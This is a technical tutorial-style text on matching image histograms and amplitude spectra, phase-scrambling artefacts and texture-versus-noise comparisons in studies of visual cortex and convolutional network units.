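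Histogram shape can strongly affect what a network learns. Salvas-Hébert, Dupuis-Roy and colleagues (2026), in *The SHINIER the Better*, trained two convolutional networks to distinguish cats from dogs. One network's training images all had the same histogram. In the other's, the cats had a histogram skewed towards one end of the grey scale and the dogs had one skewed towards the other. Half the test images had one skewed histogram and half had the other, regardless of the animal. The first network was right 77% of the time and the second 50%, which is chance. The second network had evidently learned to classify images by their histograms instead of the animal's appearance. This does not show how strongly units in an ordinary pretrained network respond to histogram shape, because histograms would rarely predict the category so reliably in its training images.

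### Matching the amplitude spectrum

SHINE's other two operations change an image's Fourier amplitudes but keep its phases, so edges stay roughly where they were. Phase scrambling instead keeps the amplitudes and randomizes the phases. The milder SHINE operation equates the rotational average, which is the average amplitude at each spatial frequency across all orientations. At each frequency, the program multiplies the image's amplitudes by the ratio of the target's summed amplitude to the image's.

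Suppose that at some frequency one image has an amplitude of 6 for vertical stripes and 2 for horizontal stripes, while another has 1 for each. The average of the two spectra is 3.5 and 1.5, which sum to 5. The program multiplies the first image's amplitudes by 5/8, giving 3.75 and 1.25, and the second image's by 5/2, giving 2.5 and 2.5. Each image's amplitudes now sum to 5, but a unit that prefers vertical stripes could still respond more to the first image.

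Image contrast would also still differ. It is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared amplitudes, which is 3.75² + 1.25² = 15.6 for the first image and 2.5² + 2.5² = 12.5 for the second. If these were the only patterns, the first image would have about 12% more contrast. A researcher who matches only the rotational average should therefore measure contrast afterwards.

Full spectrum matching gives both images the amplitudes 3.5 and 1.5, and equates their amplitudes at every other frequency and orientation. This also equates mean intensity and image contrast, as long as all pixel values stay within range. Only the phase spectrum can still differ. The results often look cloudy, and the damage depends on how different the original images were. Faces matched to other faces usually look better than faces matched to cars.

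Both operations can produce pixel values outside the range from 0 to 255. SHINE finds the lowest and highest values in the whole set and applies one rescaling to every image, because rescaling each image separately would undo the matching. As a result, a few extreme pixels in one image can reduce contrast in all of them. An alternative setting uses the average minimum and maximum across images, which preserves more contrast but clips some pixel values, so the match is slightly imperfect.

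### Why the histogram and spectrum disturb each other

A researcher can't simply match images on histogram and then on amplitude spectrum, or the reverse, because the second match can undo the first. For example, the four-pixel rows (0, 0, 10, 10) and (0, 10, 0, 10) have identical histograms, but the first consists of one broad stripe and the second of fine ones. Giving both rows the average of their amplitude spectra while keeping their phases (and treating the phase of an absent wave as zero) turns them into (5, 0, 10, 5) and (6.0, 7.5, −1.0, 7.5). The amplitude spectra now match, but the histograms differ and one pixel is darker than black. Matching the histograms again would change the differences between neighbouring pixels, and therefore the strength of the waves.

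SHINE handles this by alternating the two steps and recalculating the targets each time. After one round the images are already more alike in both respects, so the next corrections tend to be smaller and disturb less. Willenbockel and colleagues ran 20 rounds on two pairs of images, a face and a car, and two natural scenes. They measured the remaining difference within each pair as a root-mean-square error.

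| | Face and car | Two scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrum error before matching | 30.74 | 21.40 |
| Histogram error before matching | 0.0069 | 0.0046 |
| SSIM after 1 and 20 rounds, histogram first | 0.76, 0.74 | 0.80, 0.80 |
| SSIM after 1 and 20 rounds, spectrum first | 0.80, 0.78 | 0.81, 0.81 |

They plotted the errors after matching but didn't list the values. The graph scales end at 2 for spectra and 0.0015 for histograms, so at most about a tenth of the original spectrum error and a third of the original histogram error remained. The property matched last in each round was almost perfectly equal, and the error in the other shrank towards zero, mostly in the first four rounds. Nearly all the loss in similarity to the originals happened in the first round.

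Two pairs of images are a small sample, and a set of several hundred varied photographs may converge less well. If a network's units are likely to respond to histogram shape, histogram matching should come last, as it does in SHINE's default procedure. Any resizing or cropping should come before either step, because it changes the spectrum and often the histogram. Filtering can also introduce confounds. *Spatial frequency supports the emergence of categorical representations in visual cortex* used scenes filtered at different spatial frequencies, and the representations of spatial frequency in its brain recordings depended on image contrast.

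### Colour, rounding and borders in SHINE's successors

*SHINE_color* (Dal Ben, 2023) extended the toolbox to colour images and to video, which it processes frame by frame. It can apply each operation separately to the red, green and blue channels. Dal Ben recommends this approach for spectra, but for means and histograms recommends converting the image to a format that stores lightness apart from colour, altering the lightness, and converting back. One such format is HSV (hue, saturation, value). Its "value" is the largest of the red, green and blue numbers, so pure blue and white have the same value although white is far brighter. Images matched in HSV can therefore still differ in brightness when converted to grey.

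SHINIER, the newer version by Salvas-Hébert and colleagues, runs in Python, the language of most work on neural networks. It breaks ties in histogram matching with a method that Coltuc, Bolon and Chassery published in 2006. When two pixels have the same value, the program compares the average shades around them and ranks the pixel with the lighter surroundings higher. According to SHINIER's *API Reference*, the default setting uses random noise only if ties persist, as in the middle of a large uniform patch.

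The program calculates with fractional values and rounds them to whole numbers at the end, which disturbs the match slightly. The scaled images A and B would become (23, 33, 42, 52) and (27, 27, 48, 48), with standard deviations of 10.74 and 10.50. In a large photograph, such errors mostly cancel. Optional dithering spreads the rounding error over neighbouring pixels or adds a little noise before rounding. Networks can accept fractional pixel values, so a researcher who writes the matching code can leave out the rounding.

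Spectrum matching causes problems at image borders because the Fourier transform treats an image as a tile repeated in all directions. If the sky at the top meets the ground at the bottom, the repetition creates a sharp edge that is not in the photograph. SHINIER's *Documentation* describes an option that surrounds each image with a mirrored copy of itself before the transform and crops the result afterwards. This moves the false edges away from the picture. But the match then applies to the enlarged image, so the spectrum of the cropped image is worth checking.

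By default, SHINIER changes only the luminance of colour images and keeps each pixel's colour. Screens cannot display some combinations of luminance and colour, so when one occurs, the program reduces the saturation of the affected image. If this happens more often in one condition than in the other, matching luminance creates a difference in saturation between them. A dataset-wide setting avoids this by applying the same reduction to every image.

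SHINIER also matches luminance by default on a scale proportional to physical light, which suits human observers better than networks. A network usually receives the stored pixel values, which are not proportional to light. For example, a uniform grey image at half the maximum light and an image with half its pixels at 20% and half at 80% both have a mean of 0.5 in physical light, but their stored sRGB values average 0.74 and 0.70. To equate what the network receives, a researcher can switch off the conversion to physical light so that SHINIER works directly on the stored values.

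### Selecting similar images and adjusting for differences

Some researchers prefer not to alter images. *You won't believe what this guy is doing with the potato* presents 240 photographs of people using objects in expected or unexpected ways. The researchers tried SHINE, noticed that it distorted the photographs, and used it only to measure the originals. Mean intensity was 146.1 for the expected actions and 145.8 for the unexpected ones. A Bayesian test favoured no difference by about eight to one.

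Bainbridge and Oliva (2015), in *A toolbox and sample object perception data for equalization of natural images*, offer the Natural Image Statistical Toolbox, software for choosing suitable images from a larger collection. It compares image sets in spatial frequency, colour and the share of the picture that an object fills. They used it to assemble four sets of 40 objects from unaltered photographs, in a factorial design that crosses the objects' physical size with whether people use them with one hand or two. The sets do not differ significantly in average colour, luminance, spatial frequency or white space.

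Selection has drawbacks too. It equates sets only on average, and a non-significant test doesn't prove that they are equal. With 40 images per set, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.63 standard deviations, and it often misses smaller ones. The chosen images may also be unusual for their category. If indoor scenes are generally darker than beaches, matching their brightness means choosing bright rooms and dark beaches. Researchers studying networks can at least choose from millions of photographs, and they can report the size of the remaining difference instead of only testing whether it is significant.

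Researchers can sometimes hold the pixels constant and change only what people see. "Visual anagrams" are pictures that look like one object upright and another when rotated, so both versions have the same histogram. Boger and Firestone used them to study how an object's familiar size affects judgements of picture size. In a reply, *Centre-of-Mass Confounds Contribute to Familiar Size Stroop Effects* argues that the position of the pictures' visual mass contributed to the effect with these stimuli.

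Researchers can also leave the images unequal and adjust for the difference in the analysis. For image $k$, let $c_k$ be 1 for a photograph and 0 for noise, and let $s_k$ be a statistic such as mean intensity. A regression then estimates

$$r_k = \beta_0 + \beta_1 c_k + \beta_2 s_k + \varepsilon_k$$

where $r_k$ is the unit's response, $\beta_1$ is the effect of the category at equal intensity, and $\varepsilon_k$ is what the model leaves unexplained. This requires overlap between the sets. Plain noise images all have almost exactly the same mean intensity, 0.50. If the photographs are all brighter, the estimate of $\beta_2$ comes from the photographs alone and the model has to extend it to a range where there are none. It also assumes that the effects add in a straight line, and the ReLU makes that unlikely for many units.

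When a category and a statistic vary together, regression can't determine how much of their shared influence belongs to each. Suppose category alone explains 40% of the variation in a unit's response, mean intensity alone explains 30%, and both together explain 50%. Then 20% belongs only to category, 10% only to intensity, and the remaining 20% could belong to either. *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features to representational similarity* reduced this problem by selecting scenes in which the explanatory features were as weakly correlated as possible before dividing up the variance. Researchers who want to adjust for more properties than SHINE equates can measure them with the scripts that *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* (2024) collects from several laboratories.

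A simpler check is to split the images by brightness. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* divided its face images into 45 brighter and 55 darker ones and compared the responses at face-selective sites in the brain. If brightness were responsible for the selectivity, the two groups should produce different responses.

### The objection to matching

One objection to all these methods is that low-level statistics may be part of what distinguishes a category. Photographs of buildings have many vertical and horizontal edges, and full spectrum matching gives some of that pattern to forests and takes some away from buildings. *Scene content is predominantly conveyed by high spatial frequencies* points out that everything the visual system processes begins as low-level features. It also describes a 2014 study by Watson and colleagues, which concluded that the parahippocampal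 place area has no true representation of scene categories because oriented filters could account for its responses. Those filters could equally be how the region distinguishes the categories. *Spatially Pooled Contrast Responses Predict Neural and Perceptual Similarity* describes a continuing debate over whether people use such statistics to categorise scenes, and suggests that the answer depends on the type of image.

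Matching may also make images unnatural. *Objective Neural Markers of Identity Familiarization via Passive Exposure* notes that departures from the usual statistics of natural images can cause atypical responses. *The position of visual word forms in the anatomical and representational space* matched images with SHINE and then had to make sure that viewers could still tell what each one showed. A network trained on ordinary photographs may respond less to a cloudy, speckled face simply because it was never shown similar images. If selectivity disappears after matching, either the lost statistic or the damage to the image could be the reason.

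The first part of the objection is right if researchers claim only that a unit's response distinguishes buildings from forests in ordinary photographs, because that claim doesn't require matched images. But they usually want to claim that the unit responds to the structure of buildings. Orientation statistics or brightness could also produce the response to unmatched images, so for this claim a result from unmatched images is no easier to interpret than one from damaged images.

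Testing both the original and the matched images removes some of this ambiguity. Adding a third set, matched only within each category, helps further because these images have undergone the same kind of editing but keep the difference between the categories. Users can create this set by running SHINE on each category separately.

| Selectivity in originals | Matched within categories | Matched across categories | Likely explanation |
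|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The unit does not need the matched statistics |
| Yes | Yes | No | The unit relied on a difference in those statistics |
| Yes | No | No | Editing damaged what the unit responds to |
| No | No | Yes | A difference in the statistics had hidden the selectivity |

The second row is less certain than it looks, because matching a building to other buildings usually alters it less than matching it to forests. Reporting SSIM for each version would show whether they were altered by similar amounts. Even in the first row, the unit might be responding to an unmatched statistic.

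Comparing d-prime between versions can also mislead. Matching makes the images within a set more alike, so a unit's responses to them may vary less. If the difference between the category means fell from 5 to 3 and the pooled standard deviation fell from 5 to 2, d-prime would rise from 1 to 1.5 even though the means were closer together. Studies should therefore report the means and standard deviations alongside d-prime.

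Reporting results for both the original and the matched images is practical with networks, which can process a second set of images in minutes. *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, a study of objects that happen to look like faces, repeated an analysis of 96 images after matching their spectra and histograms with SHINE_color. It used a single round of matching, so whichever property the program equated first was probably matched less closely than the other.

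## Photographs graded into phase noise

Phase scrambling can also produce a graded contrast. As an experimenter gradually randomises a photograph's phases, the picture turns into cloudy noise with the same amplitude spectrum. In 2001 Rainer, Augath and colleagues showed anaesthetised monkeys natural images blended with varying amounts of noise that had the same spectrum. They recorded the BOLD signal, the change in blood oxygen that functional MRI measures. The signal did not change steadily with the amount of noise. Rieger, Gegenfurtner and colleagues, who later ran a similar experiment on people, note in *BOLD responses in human V1 to local structure in natural scenes* that the strongest effects came at intermediate noise levels.

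This is an odd result, because a half-scrambled photograph seems to contain nothing that isn't already in the photograph or the noise. In a letter to *Current Biology*, *What causes non-monotonic tuning of fMRI response to noisy images?*, Dakin, Hess and colleagues (2002) argued that the way Rainer and colleagues made their intermediate images might have caused the result. The journal printed a reply from Rainer's group with the letter, but later researchers have generally accepted the criticism and changed how they mix phases.

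### Why averaged phases cluster at zero

A phase is an angle, so 180° and −180° are the same phase. Phases of 170° and −170° are only 20° apart, yet their arithmetic average is 0°, on the opposite side of the circle. *An objective method for measuring face detection thresholds using the sweep steady-state* (Ales, Farzin and colleagues, 2012) lists the 2001 experiment among those that interpolated linearly between each of the photograph's phases and a random one. For many pairs of phases, linear interpolation likewise goes the long way around the circle.

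The phases of a typical photograph are spread roughly evenly around the circle, and so are random ones. If $\phi$ and $\nu$ are independent and uniform between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, their average $\theta$ has the density

$$f(\theta) = \frac{1}{\pi}\left(1 - \frac{|\theta|}{\pi}\right)$$

The density of the averaged phases is a triangle that peaks at zero, at twice the uniform density of $1/(2\pi)$, and falls to nothing at $\pm\pi$. About 44% of the averaged phases lie within 45° of zero, compared with 25% at either end of the series.

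For other mixtures, let $w$ be the photograph's share. The average cosine of the mixed phases is 0 if they are spread evenly and 1 if they are all zero, and it works out as

$$A(w) = \frac{\sin^2(\pi w)}{\pi^2\, w(1-w)}$$

$A$ is 0 for the intact photograph and for pure noise, 0.27 when either contributes a quarter, and 0.41 at the halfway point. The intermediate images therefore have an alignment that is absent from both the photograph and the noise.

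A wave pattern with a phase of zero has a light stripe at the origin of the Fourier transform, which most software places in the top left corner of the image. When too many patterns have phases near zero, their light stripes coincide there and form a bright spot, which can spill over into the other corners because the transform treats the image as a repeating tile. The spot's expected share of the squared image contrast is $A^2$, or about 16% at the halfway point. The amplitudes haven't changed, so the contrast of the whole image is the same as before, but outside the spot it is about 9% lower.

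Dakin and colleagues were therefore questioning the distribution of contrast within the images, not the total. A brain region that responded to local contrast near the middle of the picture would respond least to the intermediate images, and one that responded to local contrast in the corner would respond most to them, even if neither region was sensitive to objects. This arithmetic shows that the artefact exists, but not that it was large enough to explain the monkey data.

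### Mixing phases without the artefact

The remedy that Ales and colleagues credit to Dakin is called weighted mean phase. It treats each phase as an arrow of length 1, adds the two arrows in the desired proportions and takes the direction of the result:

$$\theta = \operatorname{atan2}\big(w\sin\phi + (1-w)\sin\nu,\;\; w\cos\phi + (1-w)\cos\nu\big)$$

Here atan2 is the inverse tangent that returns an angle anywhere on the circle. The mixed phases do not favour any direction, because neither original set does. Rousselet, Pernet and colleagues (2008), in *Parametric study of EEG sensitivity to phase noise during face processing*, used this method to grade faces into phase noise in 11 steps.

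Its weakness is that equal steps in $w$ do not give equal steps in phase. If the photograph's phase is 0° and the random one is 170°, mixing in 25% noise shifts the phase by only 5°, while 50% shifts it by 85° and 75% by 165°. When the two phases are far apart, the mixture's phase changes mostly in the middle of the series, so a unit's response might jump there only because the images change more at that point.

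Ales and colleagues instead moved each phase the shorter way round the circle, in equal steps of 42.5° for the same pair. Rieger and colleagues added a random angle between $-h$ and $h$ to each phase, wrapped the result round the circle, and raised $h$ from 30° to 180°. The two methods are equivalent because the shorter way from a phase to a random one is equally likely to be any angle from −180° to 180°, so going half the way adds a random angle between −90° and 90°.

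Sadr and Sinha's 2004 method shifts the phases of half the wave patterns the shorter way around the circle and the rest the longer way. This also prevents the clustering at zero, but Ales and colleagues warn that contrast can jump between neighbouring images in the series.

### Contours and textures with the same statistics

Dumoulin, Dakin and Hess (2008) point out in *Sparsely distributed contours dominate extra-striate responses to complex scenes* that even faultless scrambling changes two things at once. A photograph contains both contours, which are extended edges with plainer areas between them, and texture, which is dense detail whose exact position hardly matters. Scrambling turns the whole picture into texture, so a weaker response could be due to the lost contours or the added texture.

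To separate the two, Dumoulin and colleagues made three versions of 200 photographs. In the full version, every pixel became black or white depending on whether it was darker or lighter than its blurred surroundings. The contour version kept the half of these pixels with the strongest local edges and set the others to mid-grey, and the texture version kept the other half. The scenes remained easy to recognise. The photographs had to be reduced to black and white because the contour regions in the originals had about 8% more image contrast and about 5% higher kurtosis than the textured ones.

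| | Full | Contour | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMS image contrast, relative to full | 100% | 71.3% | 70.0% |
| White pixels | 50.6% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| Mid-grey pixels | 0% | 49.1% | 50.9% |
| Black pixels | 49.4% | 25.9% | 24.7% |

Because half their pixels are mid-grey, the contour and texture images should have the square root of one half, or 71%, of the full images' contrast, and they did. The kurtosis of the pixel values is about 1 for the full images and about 2 for both the contour and texture images, so a difference in response between contour and texture images cannot come from the histogram. Their amplitude spectra were also very similar.

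Six experienced observers took part, and the group activation maps average data from five of them. To keep their attention on the images, the observers judged which of two successive pictures had higher contrast, and they were right 96 to 98% of the time for every kind of image. V1, the first cortical area to receive visual input, responded most to the full images, which have the most contrast energy. Later areas, from V3 to hV4, responded most to the contour images and about equally to the full and texture images, even though full images have much more contrast energy than texture images. No part of the cortex responded most to texture images.

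Three observers also saw synthetic images with similar statistics but no recognisable content. The pattern was the same and even clearer, so recognition does not explain the later areas' preference for contours.

The contour images still had slightly more local contrast than the texture images, partly because the texture images included smooth areas such as sky. To test whether such differences caused the later areas' preference for contours, Dumoulin and colleagues used synthetic images in which a random half of the pixels was grey. These images had statistics between those of contour and texture images, so they should have produced an intermediate response if the differences had caused the preference. The later areas instead responded to them much as they did to texture. This argument assumes that the response is proportional to the statistic, which would be false if the response had a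 threshold.

Across the seven kinds of image in the two experiments, contrast energy accounted for 87% of the variation in V1's response but only 9% in V3. Sparseness (the share of mid-grey pixels) and contours together accounted for 78% in V3. Seven data points are few for such comparisons. In V1, sparseness alone also accounted for 87%, because the images with the most contrast energy were the least sparse, so the regression cannot separate their effects there.

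The later areas also violate pure insertion. Putting the texture back into a contour image lowered their response, although it added contrast energy. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest that nearby texture suppresses the response to contours, much as contrast energy did in the dividing unit described earlier. An experimenter who compared only full and texture images would find little difference in these areas and might conclude that contours do not affect them.

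### Constant image contrast, falling sparseness

Phase scrambling makes a photograph less sparse (lowering its kurtosis) but preserves image contrast. Rieger and colleagues used it in 2013 to test whether V1 saves energy by representing sparse scenes with only a few active neurons. If so, V1's total activity should rise as scenes become less sparse, whereas it should stay the same if it depends only on contrast energy.

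The researchers took care to keep image contrast constant. A screen's light output rises roughly as the square of the pixel value, which would distort the amplitude spectrum, so they measured their displays and corrected for this. They also lowered the photographs' contrast by 10% before scrambling, so that less than 0.5% of pixels fell outside the available range. Image contrast then varied by less than 0.6% across the series.

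The kurtosis figures below come from the outputs of a bank of edge filters. Rieger and colleagues subtract 3 from kurtosis, so a bell curve has a value of about 0. The middle column gives the expected correlation between the pixels of the scrambled and original images, which for this method is $\sin(h)/h$, with $h$ in radians.

| Largest phase change $h$ | Expected correlation with the photograph | Kurtosis of filter outputs |
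|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 12.3 |
| 30° | 0.95 | 10.6 |
| 60° | 0.83 | 7.1 |
| 90° | 0.64 | 3.9 |
| 135° | 0.30 | 1.7 |
| 180° | 0.00 | 1.6 |

Four people viewed the series in the scanner while doing a demanding task at the centre of the screen. V1's response did not change significantly with phase noise. With the response to the intact photographs set to 1, the 95% confidence interval for the slope ran from −0.0005 to 0.0006 per degree. Over 180°, that range includes anything from a 9% fall to an 11% rise, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. When image contrast also varied, V1's response followed it.

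Functional MRI is too slow to separate early responses from later feedback, which could have cancelled an early difference. Rieger and colleagues therefore also recorded the brain's magnetic fields with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which has millisecond resolution. In the nine people whose data they analysed, phase noise had no detectable effect on V1 between 50 and 100 milliseconds after an image appeared. Some sensors detected differences from 86 milliseconds, which the researchers attribute to later visual areas.

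*BOLD response to spatial phase congruency in human brain* (Perna, Tosetti and colleagues, 2008) had reached a different conclusion about V1. Nine people viewed three kinds of pattern with the same amplitude spectrum and image contrast. The first was a checkerboard filtered so that mainly its edges remained. Shifting its phases by 90° turned the edges into lines, and randomising them produced noise. V1 responded more to edges and lines than to noise but did not distinguish edges from lines, as two later areas did.

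Their explanation begins with local energy $E$, a measure of how strongly edge and line filters together respond at one place in the image. Perna and colleagues pass it through a response curve and add up the results over all places:

$$R = \sum \frac{E^{\gamma}}{E^{\gamma} + g^{\gamma}}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ controls how steeply the response rises, and $g$ is the energy at which it reaches half its maximum.

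Suppose an image of a line has local energies of 2, 0, 0 and 0 at four places, and a noise image has 1, 1, 1 and 1. The squares add up to 4 in both, as they must if the amplitude spectra are equal. With $g$ set to 4 and an exponent of 2, the average response is 0.050 for the line and 0.059 for the noise. With an exponent of 3, the line has the higher average, 0.028 compared with 0.015, because the steeper curve produces more total response from one high energy than from several low ones. If contrast then rises fourfold, the response to the line's one high energy saturates, and the average is 0.22 for the line and 0.50 for the noise.

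In the experiment, an exponent of about 3 fitted V1 best. The preference for edges and lines held over a range of low contrasts but shrank sharply at 8.5%, the highest contrast tested, though it did not reverse as in the example.

### Where the brain studies disagree

Earlier studies of V1 only partly agree with the flat result. Olman and colleagues (2004) found no effect of scrambling natural images. In a 2006 study by Tjan, Lestou and Kourtzi, about half the participants showed a slight preference for natural images over noise. Researchers also describe the original monkey data differently. Rieger and colleagues report similar responses to intact and fully scrambled images, whereas Dumoulin and colleagues and Perna and colleagues report that V1 preferred the intact ones. Felsen, Touryan and colleagues recorded from single cells in *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes*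 (2005). They found that complex cells, which tolerate small shifts in an edge's position, were more sensitive to their preferred features in natural images than in random ones. Simple cells showed no such difference.

Perna and colleagues attribute Olman's null result to high image contrast, at which their model predicts little or no difference. The same might be true of Rieger's photographs, although V1 was not completely saturated in that study, since it still responded to changes in contrast. Another explanation, from Dumoulin and colleagues, is that many of Olman's pictures were forest scenes, which are already largely texture, so scrambling them removes few contours. Rainer's pictures, by contrast, contained many objects.

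Rieger and colleagues object that Dumoulin's black-and-white images are highly artificial, may have altered spectra, and cannot show how kurtosis affects the response because their kurtosis is matched. The last point is correct, but the matching also let Dumoulin and colleagues show that the arrangement of edges matters in later areas when the histogram does not differ. The evidence for this is much more consistent than that about V1. Rieger's MEG differences and Perna's scans also indicate that later areas are sensitive to phase.

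### Showing the series to a network

A single edge filter in a network's first layer can reproduce most of this disagreement. Phase scrambling preserves the standard deviation of the filter's outputs over an image, because the amplitude spectrum determines it. But scrambling changes the shape of their distribution from sharply peaked with long tails to roughly a bell curve. For illustration, the table assumes that the photograph's outputs follow a two-sided exponential distribution, which has a kurtosis of 6, compared with 3 for a bell curve. It gives the unit's average activation after subtracting a threshold and applying a ReLU, in standard deviations of the filter output.

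| Threshold, in standard deviations | Photograph | Phase noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.354 | 0.399 |
| 1 | 0.086 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.008 |

With no threshold, the channel responds about 11% less to the photograph than to the noise. At a threshold of 1 the two responses are nearly equal, and at 2 the photograph produces two and a half times as much activation as the noise. In a real network, a negative bias acts as the threshold. Three channels with the same filter but different biases could therefore give falling, flat and rising curves across a series graded from noise to photograph, even though none of them is sensitive to objects and mean intensity, image contrast and amplitude spectrum are constant.

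Researchers who use such a series should therefore plot more than image contrast at each step. Rousselet and colleagues plotted the skewness (asymmetry) and kurtosis of their pixel values, and both rose steadily as the faces emerged from the noise. The kurtosis of edge-filter outputs is just as important, because a filter can respond to changes that don't appear in the pixel histogram. Researchers should map local contrast as well as average it. Averaging the maps of many images at the same step would reveal a bright corner, which the contrast of the whole image cannot show. The average cosine of the phases is another quick test, since it should stay near zero at every step. The share of clipped pixels shows whether the amplitudes were preserved.

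These statistics change at different rates. In Rieger's series, filter kurtosis hardly changes between 135° and 180°, while the expected correlation with the original falls from 0.30 to zero. If a unit responds to sparse edges, its response should barely change over that last step, but if it matches the particular photograph pixel by pixel, its response should keep changing.

| What drives the unit | Response from noise to photograph | Further check |
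|---|---|---|
| Image contrast or amplitude spectrum | Flat | Responds when image contrast changes |
| Bright spot from averaged phases | Peak or dip in the middle | Disappears with weighted mean phase |
| Dense texture | Falls | Prefers texture images to contour images |
| Sparse edges | Rises with the kurtosis of filter outputs | Also prefers synthetic contours to synthetic texture |
| Objects | Rises mainly where the object becomes recognisable | No preference for synthetic contours |

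The last two rows are the hardest to separate, because edges and objects emerge together. A sudden rise in the unit's response helps only if it occurs at a different point from the rise in kurtosis. Ales and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp while faces emerged from noise in 20 steps, and in most participants a response appeared abruptly at 30 to 35% phase coherence (the photograph's share in the mixture). The timing of this response correlated with when people reported seeing a face. The equivalent for a network is to compare the unit's curve with the network's classification accuracy at each step.

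Regression can help separate the effects of the statistics from those of phase noise when the two are not perfectly correlated. Rousselet and colleagues entered phase coherence, skewness and kurtosis as separate predictors of the brain's electrical response. Sensitivity to phase noise in faces began about 120 to 130 milliseconds after the image appeared, and kurtosis predicted the response better than skewness. A control experiment with textures that shared many of the faces' higher-order statistics did not fully reproduce the effect. The researchers concluded that those statistics were necessary but not sufficient for it.

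As with matched image sets, repeating the series at two or more image contrasts is worthwhile. A unit driven by thresholds or saturation may respond more strongly to photographs at one contrast and to noise at another, as in the model of Perna and colleagues.

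## Synthetic textures against spectrum-matched noise

When a photograph emerges from phase noise, its edges and objects appear together. Researchers can separate the two with pictures that have much of the fine structure of natural images but show no object. *A functional and perceptual signature of the second visual area in primates* (Freeman, Ziemba and colleagues, 2013) compared computer-generated textures of this kind with noise that had the same amplitude spectrum. The comparison distinguished V1 from V2, the next visual area, which had been difficult in earlier experiments. Other researchers then repeated it on artificial networks.

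A texture here is an image that looks much the same everywhere, such as a close-up of stone or honeycomb. It may contain many short edges and lines. Brain areas that preferred contours to dense detail in Dumoulin and colleagues' experiments could therefore prefer these textures to noise.

### From photograph to synthetic texture

The textures come from a model that Portilla and Simoncelli (2000) described in *A Parametric Texture Model Based on Joint Statistics of Complex Wavelet Coefficients*. The model summarises a photograph as a list of statistics and generates new images with the same statistics.

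The model first passes the photograph through a bank of edge filters. Freeman and colleagues used four orientations at each of four scales. At every position, each filter produces a linear output, which might be positive for a dark-to-light edge and negative for the reverse, and a magnitude or energy, which ignores that difference. The energy $E$ combines the outputs $a$ and $b$ of two versions of the filter whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart:

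$$E = \sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$$

If $a$ is 3 and $b$ is −4, the energy is 5. Linear outputs resemble the responses of simple cells in V1, and energies resemble those of complex cells.

The model then multiplies pairs of filter outputs from neighbouring positions, different orientations and neighbouring scales, and averages the products over the whole image. When the outputs are energies, a high average means the two filters tend to respond strongly in the same places. The model's statistics also include each filter's average energy and the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of the pixel values.

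Correlations across scale are one example of what this adds. A sharp edge contains both broad and fine wave patterns, so coarse and fine filters respond to it at the same place. In noise, their strongest responses usually occur in different places.

| | Coarse energy at four positions | Fine energy at four positions | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp edge | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4 |
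| Separated responses | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 4, 0 | 0 |

Each filter has the same average energy and the same sparseness in both rows. Only the product of the two shows the difference.

To generate a texture, the program starts with white noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels until the image's statistics match those of the photograph. Starting from different noise produces a different picture with the same statistics. Freeman and colleagues made 15 pictures from each of 15 photographs, for a total of 225 textures in 15 families. They then phase-scrambled each texture to make its control.

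A texture and its control therefore have the same mean intensity, image contrast and amplitude spectrum. They differ in the correlations between filters. As with any phase scrambling, they also differ in the pixel histogram and the sparseness of individual filters' outputs.

Some of the model's correlations also remain after scrambling, because the amplitude spectrum determines how linear outputs at neighbouring positions vary together. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2017) checked this with 1,000 pairs of images in *Deep Learning Predicts Correlation between a Functional Signature of Higher Visual Areas*. The correlations across position in the noise closely tracked those in the textures (r = 0.78 for linear outputs and 0.73 for energies), but the correlations across scale did so only weakly (r = 0.23 and 0.37). The subtraction therefore isolates coincidences across scale much better than those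 across position.

### The modulation index and where it fails

Freeman and colleagues scored each neuron with a modulation index. This is the ratio of difference to sum introduced earlier as an alternative to d-prime, applied to the responses to texture, $r_t$, and noise, $r_n$:

$$M = \frac{r_t - r_n}{r_t + r_n}$$

Firing rates are never negative, so the index always lies between −1 and 1. Activations recorded before a ReLU can be negative, which makes the index meaningless.

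| Response to texture | Response to noise | Modulation index |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 11 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −2 | 5 |
| −3 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −2 | Undefined |

In the third row, the index is positive even though the texture produces the lower activation. Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2020) encountered this problem in *Deep neural networks capture texture sensitivity in V2* when they recorded a network's second layer before rectification. The layer's indices matched those of V2 neurons poorly, which they attributed to the negative values.

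After the ReLU, a unit often responds to neither image in a pair, which makes the index zero divided by zero. Zhuang and colleagues calculated an index for each pair, dropped the pairs to which a unit gave no response, and averaged the rest. *Inference via sparse coding in a hierarchical vision model* also discards such pairs. Under this rule, a unit that responds faintly to one texture and to nothing else in 1,000 pairs gets the maximum index of 1, although its d-prime would be about 0.04. Anyone who uses the index should therefore report how many pairs contributed to it.

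### The reference results from V1 and V2

Freeman and colleagues recorded from 102 neurons in V1 and 103 in V2 of anaesthetised macaques, showing each image 20 times for a tenth of a second each time. Laskar and colleagues report that the average index was about 0.00 in V1 and 0.12 in V2. An index of 0.12 corresponds to a response 27% stronger for texture than for noise. Individually, 15% of V1 neurons and 63% of V2 neurons significantly preferred textures.

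The difference between V1 and V2 doesn't depend on the index. A supplementary analysis by Freeman and colleagues used raw firing rates and found no significant difference between textures and noise in V1 (p = 0.46) but a clear one in V2 (p < 0.0001). V2's preference for textures began soon after the neurons started to respond. V1 had only a weak preference late in the response, which may have come from feedback from higher areas. Functional MRI of three people also found a much stronger preference in V2 than in V1.

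Some families produced larger differences than others. People distinguished texture from noise more easily in families with higher V2 indices (r = 0.62). The corresponding correlation for V1 was 0.21 and not significant.

### Texture preference across network layers

Zhuang and colleagues tested three models. Two of them, AlexNet and a 19-layer version of VGG, were convolutional networks trained to classify photographs. The third, SHMAX, learned without labels through sparse coding, which means reconstructing the input while keeping few units active. The researchers divided each model into five large layers and counted every position in every channel as a unit.

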